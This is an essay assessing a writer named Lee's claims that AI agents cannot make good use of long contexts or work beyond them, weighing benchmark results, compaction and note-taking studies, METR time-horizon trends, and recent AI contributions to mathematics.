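MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution) is one of the hardest retrieval tests still in common use. The model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about tapirs, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the fifth. The other seven poems act as distractors. OpenAI and Google each run their own version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

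GraphWalks tests reasoning over the whole context by filling it with a network of linked nodes. In the harder variant, the model starts from one node and has to follow the links outward step by step. Both missing and wrong nodes lower the score.

| Model | Test | Shorter context | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, OpenAI's version | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
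| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, OpenAI's version | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MRCR v2, Google's version | 91.8% (128,000) | 54.0% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, tracing links | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, tracing links | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

The decline has nearly disappeared on OpenAI's test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports that in the longest contexts GPT-5.6 Sol fell 26.2 points short of a perfect score, while GPT-6 Astra falls 3.7 points short. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. That seems fair for the task of finding the right passage among similar ones.

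Other models still lagged in mid-2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, from July, reports a score at one million tokens little more than half that at 128,000. A month later, its successor improved to 97.0% at 128,000 tokens, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra at 93.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 81.5%, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives no score at one million. Both Flash models are small and fast, so their results are weak evidence about the larger Gemini 4.

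The GraphWalks results, which Agentpedia reports from Anthropic's documentation, suggest that reasoning over a long context is harder than searching it. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it only had to name the nodes that link directly to a given node, and 79.4 when it had to trace links over several steps. Its multi-step score was 91.1 on shorter text, but Hong and colleagues note that a larger network also takes more work to trace, so some of the drop may come from the harder problem rather than the longer text. Mythos 5 has since had two successors.

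Lee wrote in November 2025 that leading models did not use their million-token windows effectively. A year later, this is no longer true of retrieval in general. It may still be true of work that combines many scattered facts, the kind of work long projects involve.

### Whether costly attention causes poor use

Lee traces both problems to full attention, which processes the entire context at each step. Lee argues that this takes more compute and also makes it harder for the model to use the relevant information, just as a person would struggle to write an article while thinking about breakfast in 2019 or an old breakup.

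Quadratic attention cost does not by itself make a model use long contexts poorly. The cost depends on how many comparisons the model makes between tokens. A model that makes every comparison can still give irrelevant tokens almost no weight, or it can pick the wrong token. Epoch AI's response-time tests found quadratic terms of similar size for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, yet Astra uses long contexts far better. Conversely, DeepSeek's sparse attention skipped most comparisons with no substantial loss in performance.

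There is a more specific version of Lee's idea. Anthropic researchers, whom Lee quotes, wrote that as the context grows, a model's ability to relate every token to every other "gets stretched thin". The attention formula shows how this could happen. The weights must add up to one, so each added token takes a little weight from the rest. Suppose one relevant token scores s points higher than n others, which all score the same. Its weight is

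eˢ ÷ (eˢ + n)

If the relevant token's score leads the others by s = 10, it gets 96% of the attention weight among a thousand other tokens but only 2% among a million. To keep half the weight, it needs a lead of ln n, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. Longer text therefore dilutes attention, but going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles the lead required, and a model can learn to produce larger leads. Chroma's finding that accuracy fell even without distractors is consistent with dilution, though the study measured answers, not attention weights.

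The evidence for distractors is stronger, because Chroma added them while holding the question and the needle constant. The fruitless steps in Xia and colleagues' searches probably have a similar effect. Distractors also help explain why more text tends to hurt performance in practice. A longer history is likely to contain more passages that look relevant, such as an old version of a file or a plan the agent has abandoned.

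A third proposed cause is a shortage of long examples in training. Most documents are short, so a model gets less practice at connecting facts that are hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. The evidence is indirect. In Epoch AI's data, the usable length of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 26,000 tokens in the May 2025 version to 877,000 in the June version. Google presumably changed the training between these releases and kept the basic design, although the measurements are too noisy to be sure. Epoch AI also credits much of the recent improvement to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. If training is the main cause, context rot can keep shrinking without the fundamental rethinking that Lee thought might be necessary. OpenAI's jump from Sol to Astra is consistent with that, but OpenAI has not explained the cause.

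## Working beyond the context window

Even a model that made perfect use of a million tokens would run out of room on some projects. Lee's third premise is that long tasks need far more information than a context window holds, and the fourth is that notes and retrieval cannot supply the rest. An agent can keep information in its context, in outside files, or in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

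| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | about a million tokens, word for word | until the software clears or summarizes it | the agent pays to reread it at every step |
| Outside files | practically unlimited text, code and data | until someone deletes them | the agent has to find the right passage |
| Weights | skills and associations as well as facts | until the developer retrains the model | they normally stay fixed after release |

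### One task across several contexts

Suppose a company asks an agent to replace the payment provider in its billing software. The code, old bug reports and emails come to five million tokens. The manager says the agent may test refunds but must not send any to real customers.

The agent starts with retrieval. It can search for an exact word, for example by listing every file that contains "refund", or use a search engine that represents the query and each passage as lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It then reads perhaps 20,000 of the five million tokens. This fails when the right passage uses different words, or when a wrong passage looks like a better match. The agent might find a refund routine that the company abandoned two years ago and spend an hour rewriting code that no longer runs.

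When the history approaches the limit, the software compacts it. The model writes a summary, the software clears the context, and the model resumes work from the summary. A good summary lists the finished files, the failing tests and the next step. If it omits the manager's condition, the agent has no sign that anything is missing and may start sending refunds.

Lee describes a real case in which a woman asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. Compaction dropped the instruction not to delete, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk. Software can guard against this by copying the user's original request word for word into every new context, although that doesn't protect instructions the user adds later. A safer design is for the email program to require the user's approval before any mass deletion, regardless of what remains in the agent's context.

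Compaction can also come at the wrong moment. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a search in which a model had to verify four facts to identify a mushroom named after Medusa. A summary made on a fixed schedule erased facts the model had already verified, and the model guessed "morel". In a separate test on competition mathematics, a small model's answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times over 12 rounds of compaction, so compaction helped on balance but often did harm. Letting models choose when to compact, with a short checklist, raised accuracy on web searches by 5 to 9 points over no compaction and cut the cost per question by 30 to 70%. Without the checklist, some models compacted at bad moments and others rarely compacted at all.

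Notes are files that the agent writes as it works, so it can keep many and return to any of them later. In the billing project, it might record that the new provider counts in cents while the old one counted in dollars. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Lee quotes, says that "your agent is just its files", since the agent keeps its memories even if its language model is replaced. But notes go out of date, and useful ones are hard to write. The essay *When Memories Get Good* points out that a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not. Models can also give notes too much weight. The same essay reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note where it was irrelevant.

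### How short a context can be

In the Nvidia study *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents may not need long contexts if compaction and retrieval work well enough. They first measured the cost of long contexts on rented H100 chips. Serving requests of up to 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each generated token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. On a desktop machine with a single user, the delay per token only about doubled for several models. The difference is larger in a data center, probably because long conversations take up memory that the chips could use to serve other users.

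The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks under three regimes:

- **Full history:** every action and result stays in the context.
- **Threshold compaction:** once the context passes a set length, the model summarizes it and continues in a new context with the original task and the summary.
- **Single-action compaction:** the model takes one action, observes the result, updates a written description of where things stand, and starts over.

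On six benchmarks of long-horizon work, covering software, web research and customer service, threshold compaction with limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For each model, accuracy fell by more than two points in at most 5 of the 22 settings. Estimated costs fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8 for Opus and 2.4 to 5.0 for Sol, assuming providers pass on the savings from serving short contexts.

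Single-action compaction is the harsher test because the model keeps only what it writes down. The researchers tried it on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks).

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best threshold setting | One action per context | Median peak context, full history | Median peak context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
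| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 17,000 | 8,000 |

Sol lost two to three points and Opus lost none. Three points on Terminal-Bench is about three tasks, so a difference that size could be due to chance. Still, a model that retained nothing important between actions would have done far worse.

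However, these tasks were short. The median run with full history peaked at 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, a few percent of a modern window, and the longest reached only 200,000. Sol's best threshold setting triggered compaction at 36,000 tokens, but its median run at that setting peaked at 22,000 or 23,000, so at least half of the runs never compacted. The results show that models can summarize tens of thousands of tokens without much loss, but they are weak evidence about a project of many millions of tokens, where the agent would have to summarize its own summaries hundreds of times.

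Belcak and colleagues also tested long inputs, which they stored as files for the model to search. Compared with putting the whole input into the context, this changed Opus's accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points and Sol's by +1.0 to +30.9. Some of the largest gains may come from texts too long for Opus's 200,000-token window, since some tests ran to a million tokens. But as most documents grew, the total amount the model read stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the answers depended on a small part of the text.

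The paper acknowledges that compaction fails on some tasks. If an agent watches a long series of coin tosses and must later report any one of them, a summary of limited length will eventually lose the answer. The remedy is to save the complete log and let the agent search it. Because the log can grow, it also avoids the limit on how much a fixed-size state can copy. The paper compares this to Alan Turing's definition of computation, in which a machine sees only a small part of its input at a time. A small window is enough in principle, but the machine may need a great many steps, and an agent that searches its log badly may need so many that running it is too expensive.

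### Longer tasks, same window

METR's time horizons test the third premise more directly, because they have kept rising while leading context windows have stayed near one million tokens since early 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That rate amounts to tenfold growth a year, and larger windows cannot be the cause.

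A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs or how many tokens it uses, and these can differ greatly. Li and colleagues cite a coding model that used an average of eight million tokens over 154 steps per problem, or about 52,000 tokens per step. Most of those tokens were probably the same history read repeatedly.

A week of human work may also still fit in one window, since it comes to about 500,000 tokens at Epoch AI's rough figure of 100,000 a day. Current horizons therefore don't yet contradict Lee's claim about projects that take months. A working month is about two million tokens, and at the current rate horizons would reach that length in a little over seven months, around the middle of 2027. If horizons keep doubling after that while windows stay the same size, the third premise will look much weaker.

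In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tried. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction because people differ so much in how fast they work, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to show that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

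At least one completed project was too large to fit in a single context window. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude did the work in 11 days while one engineer supervised. The original had about 535,000 lines. At ten tokens per line, reading it once would take more than five million tokens, and the new version had to be written as well, so Claude must have worked through it in pieces. A port suits this way of working unusually well because the old code specifies exactly what the new code should do, and any instance of the model can look up the part it needs. Bun shows that an agent can finish a job much larger than its window when the information that is hardest to remember is already in the files.

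Models have done less well on work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers graded. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

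The gap looks much larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares an extrapolation of METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. The extrapolation implies that leading models can do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. The companies' figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The two kinds of task are hard to compare, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum.

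Few tasks that take a person 12 minutes would fill a million-token window, so lack of space cannot explain much of this gap. Vague instructions or missing knowledge of how a particular company works could each explain part of it. The second explanation would support Lee's fourth premise.

### What notes leave out

Lee's strongest remaining argument is about knowledge that can't be put into words. Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay, and it correctly named Lee as the author but couldn't point to anything specific that identified Lee. Models acquire nearly all such implicit knowledge in training, whereas people keep forming hunches as they work. Lee suspects that original ideas develop from these hunches. An agent's notes can contain only what it can express, so its hunches are lost when a new context begins.

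Lee compares using such an agent to filling a job with a different temporary worker every week, each of whom spends hours writing notes for the next. This might be fine for a receptionist or a pharmacist, but not for someone whose value comes from years of working with the same clients.

The analogy understates what an agent can recover. A temp who reads the same documents as the previous temp won't end up with the same thoughts, but a model with the same weights and the same context will return to practically the same internal state. If the software saves the whole history and it fits in the window, a later instance can reload it and recover the hunches too. The hunches are lost only when the history is too long to reload. In that case, the fourth premise depends on the third, and a larger window or attention that takes less compute would help after all.

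The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), but he focuses on skills that never develop, while Lee worries mainly about lost insights. Patel asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. No set of instructions would let a beginner play well, because playing takes practice. Patel concludes that models will be hard to use as employees until they can learn on the job as people do.

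*When Memories Get Good* replies that better notes may be enough for most practical purposes. The agent would keep short memories permanently in its context and detailed documentation on disk. If half of a million-token window is free for memories and the agent does ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens, the space lasts 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model that can compress the old memories and continue. Developers could also train models to take better notes by rewarding a model when later copies succeed with the notes it left. The author had not tested this idea.

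The plan has drawbacks that the essay doesn't address. Rereading 500,000 tokens of memories from the cache would cost 25 cents per call at Claude Opus 5's prices, and the memories would be exposed to context rot. The plan is also better suited to storing facts than skills. Under the plan, general ability, including the saxophone player's, would still improve only when a new model is released.

Changing the weights during use would address both Lee's and Patel's objections. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write study material about it, and train on that material. They rewarded the model for material that improved its later answers. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without having it in context, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on study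 material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

So a model can move what it reads into its weights and learn to do this better. But it answered fewer than half the questions correctly, even though the passages would fit easily in any context window. It also gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied more. Keeping a separate set of weights for each customer would also be expensive, because customers could no longer share one copy of the model.

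### Deep thinking without lasting memory

Lee forecast in May 2026 that people would still do the deep thinking for some years. A test came that September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of agent time. The result may owe something to human ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

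A less famous result from November gives clearer evidence of how much AI contributed. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They said that AI had produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lee's forecast therefore failed within about six months in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

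These results also weaken the reasoning behind the forecast. If originality required hunches that build up over months in one mind, agents with frozen weights and limited contexts should not have had original ideas. Their intuition from training may have been enough, or thousands of attempts may have made up for what each agent forgot.

However, mathematics is the field where forgetting does the least harm. A proof is explicit, so one agent can pass a finished step to another without losing anything essential. It is also checkable, so a program can reject a wrong step before other agents build on it. A biologist who has spent months with one set of cell cultures may know things about them that she never wrote in the lab notebook, and no program can check a hunch about which experiment to try next. Lee's essay was mainly about scientists like this. METR's test-design task is closer to their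 work than a proof is, and the best models have only just reached the borderline on that task.
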